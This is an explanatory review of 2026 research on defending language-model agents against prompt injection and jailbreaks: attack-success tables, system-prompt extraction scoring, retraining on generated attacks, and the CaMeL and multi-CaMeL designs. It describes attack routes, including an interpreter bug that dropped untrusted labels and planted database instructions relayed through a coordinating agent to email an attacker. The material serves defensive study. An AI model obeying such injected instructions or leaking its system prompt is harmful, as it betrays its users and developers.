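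All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones. Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high single-turn attack success rate but the lowest multi-turn rate of any model, about 8 per cent. More turns should not make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can open with the best single prompt and continue only if it fails. The Nova results suggest that Cisco's conversations did not include the single prompts that worked best on those models, or that the two tests used different requests. Athalye and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about image attacks when a many-step attack did worse than a one-step attack.

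The same doubt applies to the models that did worse in conversation, since part of the increase may come from different requests or tactics. Small differences between models also mean little, because an even split would give each model fewer than 100 conversations. The study does show that single-turn tests can rank models in the wrong order, since Nova 2 Lite would look like one of the weaker models in one test and the strongest in the other.

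### A filter that checks the output

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured how long defences last against an attacker that keeps trying. The target was a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three secrets in its *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions. A second copy of the same model wrote ten attacks per round, drawing on more than 40 general strategies. Each later round built on the five best attacks and on patterns in the chatbot's answers.

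A program scored each answer, giving 0.30 for every secret, 0.10 for the chatbot's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, and counted more than 20,000 attacks. The table shows when seven of the defended configurations first reached a score of 0.9, the value of all three secrets.

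| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the input with fixed rules and a language model | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Telling the model that the system prompt has priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | not in 500 rounds |
| All of the above | not in 500 rounds |

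Each of the first five had one long run, so their order may partly reflect luck. The scores jumped with little earlier sign that they would. When the security rules were placed both before and after the other instructions, a 25-round test had found one minor leak, and a tester who stopped there would have considered this a strong defence.

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks an answer if it contains pieces of the system prompt, so attackers cannot persuade it to make an exception. Nothing leaked in three runs of 5,000 attacks each against the filter, or in three further runs against all the defences combined. Deep and colleagues give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.

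This is a narrow result. The scoring program looks for exact copies of the same text that the filter blocks, so a score of zero is almost guaranteed. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs would miss a secret that the chatbot encoded or spelled out letter by letter. They also tested only single messages. The filter works because the developer knows in advance exactly which strings must not appear, but no such list exists for harmful advice in general, or for a payment that looks normal but goes to the wrong person.

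The conclusion that every defence relying on the model broke also needs qualifying, because no secret leaked in exact form when all the defences except the output filter were in place. In that setup, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, and a single exact secret would have scored 0.30. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, which sells testing tools, still recommend keeping secrets out of prompts altogether, which leaves the model with no secrets to leak.

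### Retraining on generated attacks

Developers can also run a persistent automated attacker before release and retrain the agent on the attacks that succeed. He and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker produces better training data. They ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

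The team retrained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for completing the user's task without obeying the injection, while imitation trained it to act as it would have done without the injection. The test used three attacks absent from training and 40 AgentDojo tasks, each worth 2.5 percentage points. The table gives the highest success rate among those attacks, in per cent. The last column is for a third attacker, which He and colleagues built.

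| Agent and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Only the first difference is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*), and the other three are one or two tasks. On Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size, with 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The tasks were unusually hard because He and colleagues had selected ones in which stored attacks already worked on the undefended Qwen3-4B.

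Size itself does no harm, since PIPETTE's collections were the largest and gave the most robust agents. He and colleagues suspect that the other attackers mostly reworded a few tricks. Both attackers receive some reward for variety, but variety of wording is enough to earn it. PIPETTE instead asks a language model to describe how each successful attack works and builds a dictionary of 32 recurring strategies from the descriptions. It then gives the attacker an extra reward:

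$$r = \text{success}\times(1-E)$$

Success is 1 or 0, and $E$ measures how fully the known strategies explain the attack. A successful attack with $E=0.9$ earns 0.1, while one with $E=0.2$ earns 0.8. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon earns little. $E$ depends on a language model's judgement, which He and colleagues have not checked against human ratings. They also do not claim to have shown that lack of variety was the only cause.

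The complete defence also changes the retraining. The agent learns to check whether a tool's output contains instructions and whether its next action serves the user's request. To find which words in the agent's response need correcting, the training program compares how probable each word would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection and if it had been told to obey it. A word with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 gets a positive score, $\log(0.6/0.1)\approx1.8$, and becomes more likely. This makes the agent less likely to refuse everything that looks suspicious. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 per cent. Training Llama by imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks had reduced its figure from 40 to 15 per cent.

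He and colleagues then allowed attackers about 250 attempts on each of the 40 tasks. The attackers used two search methods. One, TAP, searches a tree of variations and drops the weakest branches. The other is the search attack that Nasr and colleagues had used. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Search of Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5 | 17.5 |
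| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | The model's own training | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 |

These are good results against persistent attackers, but He and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the defence. Their threat model includes such an attacker, yet both searches ran with standard instructions and no information about PIPETTE. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, and He and colleagues accept that a larger budget may achieve more. With only 40 tasks, a measured rate of 10 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 24 per cent on tasks of this kind. Unlike the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, PIPETTE generates attacks only against the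 original agent, not the retrained one, so it cannot find weaknesses that retraining creates.

Some designers of jailbreak detectors test them against attackers who have full knowledge of the defence. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that their detector caught 85 per cent of attacks written to evade it, while an earlier detector caught almost none of the attacks written to evade that one. However, the team designed both sets of attacks themselves.

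### Restricting what untrusted text can trigger

All these training methods and detectors leave the attacker some chance of success on each attempt. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed *CaMeL*, which is designed to make certain attacks impossible even if the model is easy to fool. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that it divides the agent's work between two language models. The *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a short Python program to carry it out, but it never reads emails, web pages or other untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads that text and extracts or summarises information, but it cannot use tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks security rules before every tool call.

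Suppose a user asks an agent to email Priya a summary of Monday's minutes. The program finds the minutes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends Priya the result. Instructions hidden in the minutes can spoil the summary, but they can't make the agent delete files or write to anyone else, because the program contains no such step. If the user had asked the agent to email whoever chaired the meeting, the address would come from the minutes, and an attacker could supply a false one. The program's steps would be the same, so only a security rule could stop this. The interpreter can apply such a rule because it records that the address came from an untrusted source.

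The defence therefore guarantees that untrusted text cannot add new actions to the program, though it may influence which existing branches run and what data the program handles. As with certified image defences, the guarantee holds however the attacker searches. An attack that needs an action the program lacks will fail no matter how many times the attacker tries.

The drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing any results. It needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and it cannot change the plan in response to an unexpected result. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, where several agents divide the work, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In He and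 colleagues' single-agent tests, CaMeL lowered Qwen3-4B's completion of ordinary tasks from 62 to 58 per cent, but did not lower Llama's.

Benchmarks with predictable tasks may understate how much defences in general reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. On *AgentDyn* (2026), whose tasks require more changes of plan, every defended agent based on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks under attack than the undefended one. Meta-SecAlign completed about 80 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo but 53.4 per cent on AgentDyn.

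### Later tests of CaMeL

With stored attacks on AgentDojo, He and colleagues measured average success rates of 1.71 and 1.33 per cent against CaMeL on the two small models, compared with 33.29 and 13.48 per cent without a defence. These remaining successes need not contradict the guarantee, because an attack can reach some goals by altering the data in a permitted action. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that uses feedback to rewrite its attacks for whatever defence is in place, also found that CaMeL and another defence, ROPE, were the most robust. Both restrict where the details of a tool call may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. If a developer retrains a text detector on AutoDojo's attacks, the benchmark searches for new ones.

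Few related defences have faced such tests. According to *guardscope* (2026), there is only one published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces rules on an agent's actions. The monitor, Progent, withstood the attacks, but the test used a single attack template.

The guarantee also depends on correct software. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. CaMeL's strict mode stopped all of them, but 23.1 per cent succeeded in its normal mode because of a bug in the interpreter. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's output, the interpreter lost the label that marked the value as untrusted, so the security rules did not apply. The other defences in the study let through between 22.2 and 50.0 per cent of the attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had warned that Python makes it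 hard to prove where information flows, and recommended a simpler language for the plans.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a failure that did not require a bug. They connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection: one read a database, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted but included them in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read an instruction planted in the database and added an email to the attacker. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

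Their remedy, *multi-CaMeL*, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The team tested it on five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The fixed attacks in this test were weak, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. The case for multi-CaMeL therefore rests mainly on its design, which closes the route used by every attack that still succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent individually.
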